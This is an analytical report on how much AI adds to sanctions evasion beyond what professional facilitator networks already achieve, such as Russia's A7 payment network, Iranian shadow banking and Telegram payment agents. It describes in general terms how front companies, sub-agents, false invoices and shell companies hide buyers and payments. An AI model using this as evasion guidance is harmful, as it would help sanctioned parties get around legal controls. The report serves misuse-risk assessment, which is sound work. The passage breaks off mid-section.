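# How much does AI add to sanctions evasion? Measuring uplift against professional facilitator networks

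## What are sanctions evasion and marginal uplift?

Sanctions are legal restrictions that a government or an international body places on dealings with a country, a person, a company or a class of goods, usually to change the target's behaviour or to deny it money and technology. Sanctions evasion means deliberately getting around these restrictions. In this report, the term also covers evading export controls, the licensing rules for sensitive goods. Much evasion is carried out with the help of paid facilitators, people or firms such as lawyers, traders, shippers and payment agents who make prohibited deals possible for a fee. Facilitators were selling these services well before AI chatbots were available, so some evasion would happen without artificial intelligence (AI). Marginal uplift is the difference between what evaders manage with AI and what they would manage without it.

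### The rules and who checks them

An asset freeze applies to particular people and organisations. They keep legal title to their assets, but nobody subject to the law may move, sell or deal in them. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) calls this "blocking" and distinguishes it from seizure. The European Union also forbids making money or other resources available to anyone on its lists, and its sanctions cover more than 5,700 people and entities, according to *What types of sanctions are in place*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) explains that an American freeze extends to any company in which blocked persons together own half or more, even if the company itself is not listed. This is one reason evaders work hard to disguise who owns what.

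Trade bans cover goods, services or whole economies. The United States prohibits most dealings with Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Crimea and the so-called Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics, but only certain categories of trade with Russia.

Under export controls, a firm may need a government licence to sell a sensitive item abroad, often a "dual-use" one with both civilian and military applications. According to the US International Trade Administration's *Export Licensing* guidance, the requirement can depend on the end use or the end user as well as the item's technical characteristics. The agency also tells exporters that sending an American-made item from one foreign country to another can require a licence.

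Secondary sanctions target people and firms outside the sanctioning country's jurisdiction. The United States can penalise a foreign bank for handling certain business with a blocked person, for example by cutting off the bank's correspondent accounts, which it holds at American banks to make dollar payments. This threat can matter more to a bank in a third country than any of that country's own laws.

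OFAC investigates breaches of American sanctions and imposes civil penalties, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles most licences for dual-use goods. In the EU, member states investigate breaches and set penalties, according to the European Commission's *What are sanctions (restrictive measures)*. Officials look at a small share of transactions, and private firms do the routine checking. Smith and Poplin (2023) describe this arrangement as outsourcing key parts of national security policy.

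Banks carry the largest part of the burden of enforcing sanctions. *Decoding Sanctions*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, explains that regulators chose to rely on a fairly small number of closely supervised banks rather than on thousands of exporters, most of them lightly regulated. Banks have strong reasons to comply. American civil liability is strict, so a firm can owe a penalty for a breach it did not know about, and in January 2025 the maximum under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 per violation. British law goes further in one respect. Fazzi (2026), in *Export Controls, Sanctions, and Financial Intelligence*, found that banks there must report suspected breaches of trade sanctions, though they still report suspicions about export controls through the older money-laundering system. Smith and Poplin argue that such pressures push firms to overcomply by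 refusing business that the law allows. An evader therefore has to get past a cautious compliance department, which may be harder than finding a gap in the statute.

Banks and exporters see different parts of a trade. A bank's software compares the names and places in a payment with sanctions lists, and its staff run know-your-customer checks, which establish who customers are and who owns or controls them. RUSI points out that payment messages carry little detail about goods and that banks do not routinely receive the full export-control paperwork. The exporter knows what it is selling and who claims to be buying it, but knows little about where the buyer's money comes from.

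### One invented deal

Suppose a factory in a sanctioned country needs a new spindle for a milling machine, but the manufacturer's government bans the sale. A trading company in a third country orders the spindle as if for its own customers there, takes delivery and sends it on to the factory. Real cases can be longer. FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) records a French case in which a machine tool exported in 2020 reached Iran through three European countries and one in the Middle East. Even the simpler spindle example involves five jobs.

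| Job | What it means for the spindle | Who might do it | What advice alone cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a seller | Locating a firm that has the part and will sell to the trader | Trader | A trading history the seller trusts |
| Hiding the buyer | Keeping the factory out of the seller's and the bank's view | Lawyer, company-formation agent | A registered company and someone to answer for it |
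| Paperwork | Orders, invoices, customs declarations, statements about the end user | Trader, freight forwarder | Any licence the law requires |
| Payment | Getting the factory's money to the manufacturer | Payment agent | A bank account that survives know-your-customer checks |
| Transport | Moving the part to the third country and then onward | Shipper, freight forwarder | A carrier and customs clearance |

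FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, describes much the same division of labour, in which front companies trade in their own names, lawyers and accountants build the ownership structures, and freight forwarders and shipping agents arrange the supply chain. One person may do several of these jobs in a small deal, but each may be a full-time job in a large one.

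The last column of the table is the important one for AI. A language model can help with information, such as which firms sell spindles, and with writing, such as an invoice. Bank accounts, licences, company registrations and business relationships are forms of institutional access, which a bank, an authority or a partner has to grant and which good advice can't replace. The jobs also depend on one another, so flawless paperwork is useless if the bank turns the trader away.

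*Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a RUSI paper on AI and the financing of weapons programmes, takes a compatible view. It argues that AI increases the speed and scale of evasion, but that evaders still need intermediaries and opaque financial structures. The paper draws mainly on interviews, official reports and existing literature, and parts of it are explicitly predictions. It gives a reason to expect uplift in some of the five jobs but does not measure uplift in any of them.

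### Defining marginal uplift

For an actor *a* whose best alternative to AI is *b*, marginal uplift is

U = E[Y | AI and b] − E[Y | b]

The actor *a* is whoever is trying to evade sanctions, such as a ministry, a trading firm or a shopkeeper. The alternative *b* is the best means the actor would use without AI, which can include people as well as tools. Y is the result of interest. E stands for expected value, the average of Y over many similar deals, which is used because a single deal can succeed or fail by luck. The vertical bar means "given". The first term is the average result when the actor has AI in addition to everything in *b*, and the second term, the baseline, is the average result with *b* alone.

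Marginal uplift must compare the same actor with and without AI, with nothing else changed. Comparing evaders who use AI with evaders who don't would mix the effect of AI with the effect of being the kind of person who chooses to use it.

Y can be the chance that the spindle arrives, the cost of getting it there, the time it takes, the number of spindles moved in a year, or the chance of being caught. Each gives its own U, and these values may differ. Suppose a language model cuts the trader's drafting from a day to an hour, which lowers labour cost. If the bank needs three weeks to approve an account, the spindle arrives barely sooner and is no more likely to arrive at all. If the trader uses the spare hours to run more deals, volume rises, and the chance that an investigator notices one of them may rise too. A positive U helps the evader when Y is success or volume, and a negative U helps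 when Y is cost, time or detection.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines "harmful capability uplift" as what a determined user gains from a model beyond existing documents, search engines and ordinary software, and measures it as a ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. A ratio has no units, so it can be compared across different tasks. It becomes infinite when the baseline is zero, which the paper treats as a sign of a wholly new capability. For sanctions evasion, the difference between the success rates with and without AI seems safer. A rise from 1% to 5% is a ratio of five and a rise from 50% to 90% is a ratio of less than two, yet the second adds ten times as many completed deals per attempt. Amateurs start from lower baselines than skilled networks, so a ratio would tend to make AI look most dangerous when amateurs use it, even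 though it helps them move fewer goods.

The word "uplift" has several meanings. In safety research it usually means a gain in someone's ability that creates or increases a risk. Productivity studies use it for any improvement in people's work, and marketing analysts use "uplift modelling" for predicting which individuals will respond to a treatment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists these uses and avoids the word as a primary label because it presupposes improvement. This report uses the safety sense but does not assume that AI helps. U can be zero, and AI can also leave the evader worse off, as when a trader relies on a confident wrong answer about licensing and loses the shipment. The same paper recommends that any finding name its population, outcome and counterfactual, which correspond to *a*, Y and *b*.

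### Why an answer is not uplift

A common way to test a model for misuse, known as red-teaming, is to ask it for something harmful and see whether it complies. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these tests end once the harmful content appears and rarely measure what people could do with conventional tools. A tester who gets an answer has observed neither Y nor the baseline in the formula.

A trader might ask a chatbot whether the spindle needs an export licence and get a correct reply. If official guidance or a freight forwarder might have supplied the same fact, it was already in *b* and the chatbot only saved a few minutes. Even if the fact was new to the trader, the deal may have been bound to fail at the bank. The reply provided uplift only if it changed the outcome, because a deal that would have collapsed went through, or because a deal was completed more cheaply or escaped a check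 that would have caught it. A refusal is equally weak evidence about the outcome, since the trader can ask someone else.

Anyone estimating *b* also has to decide whether it includes older AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent on this point. Each new release may add only a little compared with last year's models, and GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief on how companies compare their own models with rivals', warns of small increases that accumulate unnoticed. Someone deciding whether to release a model may care about how much it adds to the previous one, but measuring what AI as a whole has added to evasion requires a *b* that includes no AI.

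### Three kinds of actor

A sanctioned state may have a facilitator network, a standing group of people who repeatedly do the five jobs. For that state, *b* is the network itself, including its companies, bank accounts and practised staff, so AI provides uplift only if it improves on what these professionals can already do. FATF's member jurisdictions regard state-sponsored or state-affiliated actors as the most significant threat in the financing of weapons proliferation, so even a small U could matter if it applied to a large volume of trade.

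A client who hires a network, such as a company under sanctions or a wealthy individual whose assets are at risk, is buying a result, and *b* is the service at its going price. If AI lowers facilitators' costs and competition passes the saving on, the client pays a lower fee without using AI. Fazzi notes that sanctions evasion through "professional enablers" topped the UK National Crime Agency's list of priorities in July 2025.

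A small evader is an individual or small firm that evades sanctions occasionally and has no network. The baseline *b* for a small evader depends on what they would have done without AI. If a shop owner would have paid a freight agent to handle the deal, *b* includes the agent, and comparing a chatbot with a search engine will overstate what the chatbot added. If the owner would have dropped the idea, *b* is no deal at all, and AI that merely makes the attempt seem feasible will increase the number of attempts, and quite possibly the number of people caught.

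## What do professional networks manage without AI?

For a sanctioned state, or a company that can pay for help, the baseline *b* is what professional facilitators already achieve. Nobody publishes their success rates, so the baseline has to come from exposed cases, which journalists and investigators have pieced together from leaked files, bank reports and sanctions announcements. The best documented is A7, a network that pays foreign suppliers on behalf of Russian clients. A7's staff used a language model for some of their work, so the case isn't a perfectly clean baseline, but the network's owners, cash and foreign bank accounts did not come from the model. Some of the older Iranian and Russian cases predate chatbots.

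### A7 and the Russian state

Ilan Shor and Promsvyazbank (PSB) set up A7 in Moscow in September 2024. Shor was a former banker whom a Moldovan court had sentenced to 15 years in prison for a billion-dollar bank fraud, and PSB is a state bank that mainly serves Russia's defence industry. Shor held 51% of A7 and PSB held 49%, according to *A7 Abroad* (2025), an investigation by the Centre for Information Resilience, a London non-profit. VEB.RF, a state development corporation, lent A7 money and took PSB's stake as collateral.

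PSB needed a way around the banking system because Western governments had sanctioned it and it had lost access to SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. Shor was a convicted fraudster whose scheme had used fictitious loans and shell companies, and the Centre suggests that PSB may have chosen him because he knew how to move large sums illegally. This is an inference from similarities between A7's methods and those of the money launderers he had used before.

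A7 operates quite openly inside Russia. It advertises on Moscow billboards and in airports, and President Putin joined the opening of its Vladivostok office by video link. It offers its services to customers ranging from oil and gas traders to private individuals, and in 2025 it claimed to have more than 10,000 customers.

### Sub-agents and cash

A client pays A7 in Russia, and a company in a third country, which the US Treasury calls a sub-agent, pays the client's supplier. The supplier's bank receives money from what looks like an ordinary foreign trading firm, with no Russian customer in the payment chain. In 2025 A7 claimed to have a little over 30 such companies, of which the Centre could identify at least ten with high confidence. A year later, MLex's *A7 Network uses ‘constellation’ of sub-agents to access financial system, US says* reported that the Treasury was referring to hundreds.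 A7 may have grown that fast, or the Treasury may have had better information.

The National Crime Agency's *A7 Sanctions Evasion Mechanism* (2026), an alert to British banks, adds that people inside Russia control the sub-agents, wherever the companies are registered. A7 issues false invoices to make the payments look like normal trade, and pays suppliers from pools of money it keeps outside Russia. The agency sent this out as a "flash" alert, a type that gets less analysis than its fuller warnings. The alert is only partly independent confirmation, because much of its content comes from the Centre and from a study of leaked files by another non-profit, the Open Source Centre.

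Much of the money arrives as cash. *Kremlin payment firm A7 has been pumping billions in ‘untraceable’ cash* (Rowley, 2026) uses internal A7 records to trace it to wholesale markets and other businesses around Moscow. At one market, Sadovod, at least eight teams of payment brokers took in bags of rubles from customers during the working day. Between November 2024 and July 2025, A7 processed at least 283 tons of cash, worth more than $14 billion, and trucks carried it to PSB. A7 processed at least 58 tons in the busiest month, according to Meduza's *For Russia’s sanctions-busting A7 payment service, international transfers start with bags* (2026). Most of this money was bound for China, which fits A7's statement in August 2025 that 78% of its transactions went through Chinese jurisdictions.

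This business depends on physical cash. Somebody has to count it, guard it and drive it across Moscow, and the traders have to trust that the money will be paid out at the other end.

### How much money has A7 moved?

Published figures for A7 range from about $7 billion to $166 billion, mostly because they count different things. The smallest comes from *США ввели санкции против системы, по которой РФ провела оплаты* (2026), by the Ukrainian investigative outlet Центр журналистских расследований. The largest comes from *The A7 Leaks*, an account by the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs of its work with the Open Source Centre. The Treasury's announcement of 1 October 2026, reproduced in Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026), gives the network's own total and a lower figure from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN),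 the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity.

| Amount | What it counts | Period | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $166 billion | Cryptocurrency transfers connected to A7 | Not stated | TRM Labs and the Open Source Centre |
| $91.5 billion | All of A7's transactions | As of January 2026 | A7's own claim, converted from rubles |
| Over $17 billion | Payments through sub-agents | January 2025 to June 2026 | FinCEN's investigation |
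| Over $14 billion | Cash rubles collected in Russia | November 2024 to July 2025 | Leaked A7 records |
| About $8 billion | Money through one Kyrgyz trading company | Up to April 2025 | An outside estimate in the National Crime Agency's alert |
| $6.9 billion | Payments through international banks | 2024 and 2025 | Центр журналистских расследований |

These amounts overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. The cryptocurrency total is the least useful here because a blockchain records every transfer, so money that passes through several wallets on the way to one supplier can be counted several times.

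A7's own total deserves suspicion, because a large figure helps the company win customers' confidence. A7 has also claimed to handle up to 19% of Russia's foreign trade payments, a figure the Financial Times could not verify (The Moscow Times, 2026). An anonymous source told the Russian outlet Proekt that the share was nearer 15%. Rowley reports that most of what A7 sends abroad is cash. If the leaked records covered all of that cash, A7's total for those nine months could not have been much more than $28 billion, yet the company claimed $86 billion for less than its first year. Either the records miss most of the cash or the claim is inflated, and both may be true.

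FinCEN's figure of roughly $31 million a day for 18 months is the safest lower bound. Its investigators may well have missed sub-agents, particularly ones that never handle dollars.

Even that measures more than sanctions evasion. Meduza reports that Proekt obtained A7's client list and found at least 25 companies already under American and EU sanctions, five of which make or supply combat drones. That is a tiny share of a claimed 10,000 customers, although these companies may account for a much larger share by value. A stallholder at Sadovod paying a Chinese clothing supplier may be using A7 mainly because ordinary bank transfers have become slow or impossible. Such a payment still relies on false paperwork, and since August 2025 it has also involved a company under American sanctions, but it differs from buying parts for drones.

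The one fee on record is the 0.5% commission that A7 charged individuals in September 2025. On a $10,000 payment that is $50, so even if AI made the service free to run and A7 passed on all the savings, the client would save only $50. The true cost may be higher, since A7 could also make money on the exchange rate and state loans may be keeping the price down. Still, there isn't much room for uplift if it is measured by the price an individual pays.

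### How A7 came to light

A7 first revealed itself in an October 2024 press release, in which PSB announced the service as a way to make payments "in the face of anti-Russian sanctions pressure". The details came from a leak in 2025, apparently at a Moscow IT contractor owned by an associate of Shor, according to the cybersecurity newsletter Risky Bulletin (*UK to bail out Jaguar Land Rover*).

The US Treasury sanctioned several A7 companies in August 2025. The EU had sanctioned A7 itself by early October, and in July 2026 it added two A7 subsidiaries and a deputy chairman of PSB. A7 reported that its business kept growing after the first American sanctions, from about 1,500 transactions a day in 2025 to more than 2,000 in January 2026.

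On 1 October 2026 the Treasury's OFAC sanctioned the whole network as a "significant transnational criminal organization", and FinCEN proposed a rule that would prohibit transfers of funds involving the sub-agents. FinCEN also sent banks a list of warning signs. Targeting the sub-agents makes sense because a bank that would refuse to deal with A7 itself may have been dealing with its sub-agents for months. A7 rejects the accusations and says it runs a "modern, multi-tiered compliance system".

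The Treasury also alleges that A7 has served other sanctioned customers, including Iran's central bank and its Revolutionary Guards. One sub-agent received nearly $140 million from participants in Iran's "shadow fleet", the ships that carry its sanctioned oil, according to The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor’s Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026). Another sub-agent paid about $1.6 million to a company linked to Iranian weapons procurement. A second sanctioned state can therefore pay to use an existing network instead of building its own.

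### Iranian shadow banking

Iran also uses what the Treasury calls "shadow banking", in which front companies and exchange houses collect and move money abroad for Iranian sellers because Iran's sanctioned banks can't. In June 2024 the Treasury sanctioned 44 companies and four men who had moved billions of dollars for Iran's defence ministry and Revolutionary Guards. The companies were spread over Iran, the United Arab Emirates, Hong Kong and the Marshall Islands, according to The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Shadow Banking Network*. The ratio of eleven companies to each man suggests that companies are the cheaper part of the network, but it doesn't show how many people the network employs, because sanctions lists leave out most ordinary employees.

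In March 2023, the U.S. Treasury Department acted against several dozen entities in a network that moved billions of dollars from petrochemical sales. ChatGPT had been public for only a few months, so this is about the closest example on record of a large professional operation working without chatbots. It moved money on the same scale as the networks that the Treasury exposed later. This suggests that chatbots have not transformed the business, but the evidence is weak because "billions" is too vague to show even a doubling.

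A smaller case shows that a few people can coordinate large transactions. In September 2025, the Treasury sanctioned two Iranian facilitators and more than a dozen people and groups around them. The two had coordinated purchases of more than $100 million in cryptocurrency for government oil sales (The Washington Times, 2025). The Daily Hodl (2025), a cryptocurrency news site, dates the purchases to between 2023 and 2025.

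These networks still need real banks. On 2 December 2026 FinCEN proposed cutting off the Emirati branches of United Bank Limited, a Pakistani bank, from the American banking system, and OFAC sanctioned one of the bank's employees at the same time. The Treasury estimates that the branches had processed over $775 million since January 2024 for companies that were "potentially" part of Iranian shadow banking, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Cutting UAE Branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited* (2026).

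### North Korean procurement

FATF's member jurisdictions regard North Korea as the most significant actor in financing weapons proliferation. The country has to do all five of the spindle's jobs under UN sanctions that bind every member state. FATF, drawing partly on reports by the UN's panel of experts, describes procurement networks that acquire dual-use goods, technology and know-how. The four main methods it reports for proliferation financing and sanctions evasion in general are using intermediaries, hiding who owns companies, using virtual assets such as cryptocurrency, and exploiting shipping.

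The figures cited for North Korea mostly concern revenue. Hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange ByBit in February 2025, and the regime earns additional money from other sources, including IT workers who take remote jobs abroad. The theft shows how much North Korea has to spend, but not how much its buyers get into the country. FATF says there is no agreed estimate of the money raised or moved for weapons proliferation. North Korea also has to convert stolen cryptocurrency into something suppliers will accept, and here too it uses other people's facilitators. The Treasury says A7 handled transactions related to North Korean hacks of cryptocurrency exchanges.

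Professional networks often face weak enforcement. Of the 194 jurisdictions that FATF and its regional partners had assessed by April 2025, only 16% enforced UN proliferation sanctions with high or substantial effectiveness. The share was 45% among FATF's own 38 members and 10% among the other 156. Procurement agents who can choose where to register a company or open an account therefore don't need exceptional skill. Weak enforcement raises their chance of success without AI, which leaves less for AI to add.

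### Lawyers and company agents

RUSI's *Disabling the Enablers of Sanctions Circumvention*, written with the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), an investigative journalism network, analyses more than 100 reports about professionals who helped rich Russians and Belarusians get around sanctions to keep what they own. These "enablers" include lawyers, accountants, company-formation agents, investment managers and estate agents. They set up companies and trusts and look after the assets inside them. Some also fend off questions from banks and journalists.

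A Delaware trust set up in 2017 held more than $1 billion linked to the oligarch Suleiman Kerimov. The United States sanctioned Kerimov in 2018, but the Treasury did not identify the trust as blocked until June 2022, about four years later, and nobody involved used a chatbot. The brief also describes how a Cypriot firm arranged the offshore companies and trusts that obscured Roman Abramovich's ownership of American shares. Abramovich held an estimated $2 billion in assets and cash across three large banks, and a leak of Cypriot financial records revealed the arrangement.

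Some of this work is legal when the professionals do it. Shortly before governments sanctioned Abramovich, trusts holding billions of dollars were amended to make his seven children the beneficiaries. RUSI argues that the most accomplished enablers act before the client is on any list. A lawyer who does this may never break a sanctions law, so some of the best professional service falls outside the definition of sanctions evasion.

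The four cases compare as follows.

| | A7 | Iranian shadow banking | North Korean procurement | Enablers of sanctioned Russians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs done | Payment, paperwork, hiding the buyer | Collecting export revenue, hiding its owner, reaching dollars | Buying goods, hiding the buyer, payment, shipping | Hiding and managing assets, handling banks and critics |
| People and firms | Hundreds of sub-agents, plus cash teams | 44 companies and four men in the 2024 case | Intermediaries and front companies, no total | Professional firms, with relatives and associates as owners on paper |
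| Money | Over $17 billion through sub-agents | Billions of dollars in the 2024 case | No agreed estimate | Over $1 billion in one trust |
| Fees | 0.5% for individuals | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Years | Since late 2024 | Exposed repeatedly from 2023 to 2026 | Still active in 2025 | 2017 to 2022 for the trust |
| Exposure | Its own publicity, a leak, government investigations | Treasury action | Bank reports, governments, UN experts | Leaks and Treasury action |

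### Six things facilitators sell

Clients buy six things from professional facilitators. The first is knowledge of the rules and of which arrangements tend to survive them. The second is clerical work, which means producing invoices, forms and correspondence. The third is institutional access, meaning accounts and licences like those the spindle deal needed. The fourth is trust, which includes both the client's confidence that the facilitator won't steal the money or talk and a bank's confidence in the facilitator. The fifth is capital that the facilitator can put up before the client's money arrives. The sixth is willingness to bear legal risk, since someone's name has to be on the company or the account.

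Prices would show which of these are scarce, but we can't tell from a single 0.5% commission what it pays for. The next best evidence is what the networks spent money on or took risks to get.

By that test, institutional access was scarce. In August 2025 A7 bought a Russian firm that already held brokerage, dealer and depository licences. People connected to a money-laundering network that the National Crime Agency was investigating tried to acquire a stake in a Kyrgyz bank, which the agency describes as a building block for PSB's cross-border payments. Buying into a bank is an expensive way to get an account. A7 has since looked for access in more places, including through a Nigerian payments firm that Britain later sanctioned. On the other hand, if A7 could equip hundreds of sub-agents with bank accounts, a single account can't be that hard to get. The hard part is probably getting many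 accounts that accept large sums and stay open, which would also explain why one bank's Emirati branches mattered so much to the Iranian networks.

Trust also appears to be scarce, though the evidence is more indirect. The enablers in the RUSI brief often put assets in the names of a client's relatives and associates. Swiss banks listed the sister of the oligarch Alisher Usmanov as the beneficial owner of 27 accounts. She is a gynaecologist, so she was probably chosen because she was trusted rather than for her knowledge of banking. Employees of one Swiss investment firm had commercial leverage. They threatened to move accounts elsewhere when banks asked awkward questions about clients, which only works if the bank wants to keep the firm's business.

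Capital was scarce for everyone except states. A7 could draw on a state bank and a development corporation, yet it still offered the public interest on its promissory notes. A private firm without such backers would struggle to keep pools of money ready abroad to pay thousands of suppliers.

How much legal risk matters to a facilitator depends on where they live. Shor had already been convicted and was beyond the reach of Moldovan courts, so American sanctions hurt him less than they would hurt a London solicitor. But the RUSI brief calls enabling in Britain and the EU "low cost and high reward" because so few people face consequences. It also reports a "chilling effect" when Britain and the United States sanctioned Cypriot enablers in April 2023. Many professionals seem to have been willing to do this work, and fewer remained willing where governments punished it.

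Knowledge was easier to get. According to the RUSI brief, enablers from different professions sell much the same services, and the National Crime Agency says A7's false invoicing follows "well-known practices". PSB's choice of Shor is the exception. If the Centre for Information Resilience is right about the motive, Shor got 51% of A7 for his experience of moving money illegally, which a summary of the same methods would not have replaced.

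If each of A7's 2,000 daily transactions needs half an hour of paperwork, the work would take about 125 full-time staff. At an assumed $30,000 a year each, they would cost under $4 million a year. A 0.5% commission on the $17 billion that FinCEN traced would bring in about $57 million a year. These are rough guesses, and the commission for companies may be quite different. But if they are roughly right, AI that did all of the paperwork would save A7 a modest part of its income and would not directly get it any more bank accounts.

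A shell company keeps its bank account partly by answering the bank's questions well, so AI could indirectly prolong a network's existing access by making its paperwork better or faster. If AI gives professionals much uplift, it is more likely to come this way than from cutting the cost of drafting documents.

### The networks nobody has found

All of these cases were discovered, and the usual worry is that exposed networks are less careful than hidden ones. There is some support for this, such as A7 advertising at airports. FATF notes that investigations rely on reports of suspicious activity, so a network that never gives a bank cause for suspicion may never enter the record. Cases are also more likely to surface in countries that enforce sanctions well, and by FATF's figures most countries don't. If the hidden networks are better, the true baseline for performance without AI is higher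 than these cases suggest, and AI has less room to improve on it.

Leaks introduce a different bias, towards large operations and away from a single well-connected broker with a phone, because they tend to happen to organisations with contractors, databases and many staff. A7's secrets leaked through an IT contractor, and the enablers' through the files of professional firms. Treasury announcements have the same bias, since an agency with limited staff will prioritise networks that moved billions.

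The cases also leave out failures. When a bank turns down a facilitator's first shell company and the facilitator gives up, no one writes a report about it. Counting only networks that lasted long enough to be worth exposing makes the average professional look more capable than he is. So the cases are good evidence that the best-connected networks could move billions of dollars without AI, but poor evidence of how likely an ordinary facilitator is to complete an ordinary deal, which is the number needed for E[Y | *b*].

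## What could a small evader do or buy without AI?

Without AI, a small evader can pay someone to arrange the deal or try to arrange it themselves, using email, a search engine and help from relatives.

### Hiring help on Telegram

Willing agents are easy to find. Reporters from SourceMaterial, a British investigative outlet, and its partner Delfi posed as Russian or European businessmen and approached nine payment providers on the messaging app Telegram. Seven were eager to help (Peutherer 2026, *‘There will be no trace’*). OCCRP's *There Will Be No Trace*, another account of the same investigation, describes a supposed Russian buyer who wanted to pay a German drone supplier without the German bank realising that the money came from Russia. EU sanctions forbid nearly all drone exports to Russia, as well as helping anyone get around the ban. The agent, who called himself Dima, seemed untroubled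 by this and offered foreign companies to make the payment and paperwork to explain it.

Seven out of nine is a high rate, but the sample is very small. Even if the reporters had picked the nine firms at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 97%, and these firms market themselves to people with payment problems. The reporters also measured willingness to help, which is weaker evidence than a completed payment. Peutherer doesn't report that any agent completed a prohibited payment, and gives no commission rate. Dima's firm does not appear to be registered in any country, so a customer would have had little except his word to rely on.

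Agents seem to check their customers lightly. In October 2024, investigators from Transparency International's Russian branch posed as a Hong Kong electronics exporter and contacted Exved, a Russian payment firm. They sent a one-page company summary without passports or proof of ownership. GIJN's *How We Investigated a Global Crypto Laundromat* recounts that less than half an hour later they were in a private chat with a lawyer, a finance manager and a compliance officer. The investigators had kept their cover story simple because they expected only a routine, superficial check, and the check was as superficial as they expected.

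So a customer doesn't need to understand sanctions law or draft a convincing invoice, because the agent sells both services. But the customer can't easily tell whether the agent is honest. One reviewer on a Russian ratings site accused Adwin, another provider the reporters approached, of stealing customers' money, which Adwin's representative denied. The Moscow Times' *Bank of China Halts Payments With Sanctioned Russian Lenders* (2024) reported experts' warnings that a shift to opaque intermediaries would increase fraud. A customer defrauded while buying banned drones would struggle to recover the money in court. A 5% chance of losing the whole payment costs as much on average as a 5% commission, and a small firm may not survive the loss.

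### What agents charge

Published fees indicate how scarce help is, and they mostly concern payments from Russia to China. There are three main sources. *China Track bank netting system shields Russia China trade from Western eyes*, in The Standard, carries a Reuters report, and Harici's *New Russia-China payment network cuts trade costs* (2025) retells Reuters reporting from the same month, so the two are not independent. The third is *The Rise of Russia's Foreign Trade Middlemen* (Prokopenko and Kolyandr, 2024).

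| When | Cost, as a share of the payment | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Up to 12% | Payments to China at the worst point | The Standard, Harici |
| Autumn 2024 | Usually up to about 8% | Agents' fees on cross-border payments | Prokopenko and Kolyandr |
| April 2025 | 2–3% on average | Large corporate clients, including currency costs | Harici |
| April 2025 | Up to 4% | Small and medium-sized firms | Harici |
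| April 2025 | From about 1% | Imports through a bank-run scheme, mainly for large companies | The Standard |

Suppose the factory's trader has to send $50,000 abroad for spindles. At the 2024 peak, an agent might have charged $6,000. A year later, a small firm would have paid at most $2,000. If AI had replaced the agent completely and at no cost, the trader could have saved at most $2,000 on that payment in 2025.

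Fees were high in 2024 because ordinary bank transfers had largely stopped working. American threats of secondary sanctions had frightened Chinese banks, which by July were returning about 80% of Russian customers' yuan transfers, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Some 80% of Russian payments to China returned amid increasing Western pressure* (2024). Prokopenko and Kolyandr cite a Russian newspaper's estimate that agents handled less than 20% of trade at the start of that summer and as much as 80% of cross-border payments by the autumn. PYMNTS's *Middlemen Handle 50% of Russia's Payments to China* gives a lower estimate. Either way, thousands of firms started looking for agents within a few months.

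Fees then fell by two thirds as supply grew. Reuters' sources credited the fall to new arrangements in which large Russian banks offset importers' payments against exporters' earnings, and to competition among the many firms that had started offering alternatives. Chatbots were available throughout, so this market wasn't entirely without AI, but nobody interviewed mentioned AI as a reason for the fall. If a new model had come out just before fees fell, a researcher might easily have credited the model.

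There is little evidence on prices since then, though conditions seem easier. A Bank of Russia survey of 11,600 businesses found that importers' payment problems were gradually easing, according to Interfax's *Russia's cooling domestic demand curbs companies' appetite for imports* (2025). A7 was charging individuals 0.5% by September 2025. In July 2026 the news agency NIA-Federation reported that some banks had cut their fees for small firms' transfers to China to 0.2%, though that is the price of an ordinary transfer, not of an agent. In June 2026 Boris Titov, a Kremlin envoy, told the state agency TASS that the alternative channels still cost somewhat more than ordinary transfers, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. Chinese banks were tightening their checks again that month, according to Ma (2026), in *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?*, so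 the price could well rise.

None of these prices is for importing drones. The bank-run scheme accepts only goods that are not under sanctions, and many customers of ordinary agents import goods such as building materials. An agent who handles banned goods takes a larger legal risk and presumably charges more for it, but no reliable published rate exists. The fee also has to cover currency costs and payments that get stuck, as well as the agent's scarce skill.

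Large companies get better service as well as a lower price. In the bank-run scheme, the banks guarantee settlement and offer protection if a payment agent defaults. A small firm that finds an agent on Telegram pays up to four times as much and bears the risk of theft.

### Doing it alone

Instead of using an agent, a trader could try one bank after another. A source told Reuters in 2024 that many Russian businessmen did this, opening accounts at different banks and trying the next one when a payment failed. If 20% of transfers went through and each attempt were independent, a trader would have had a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). The real chance was probably lower, because a payment that one bank rejects is likely to look bad to the next bank too. Trying several banks was also slow, since a bank could hold a transfer for weeks before returning it.

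Hiding who is buying usually takes a shell company. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how hard it is for a stranger to get one. They posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries, asking for a company whose owners would stay confidential. International standards require such firms to identify their customers. The researchers randomly varied the emails. Some senders looked harmless, some showed signs of corruption or terrorist financing, and other versions mentioned the legal rules or offered to pay extra.

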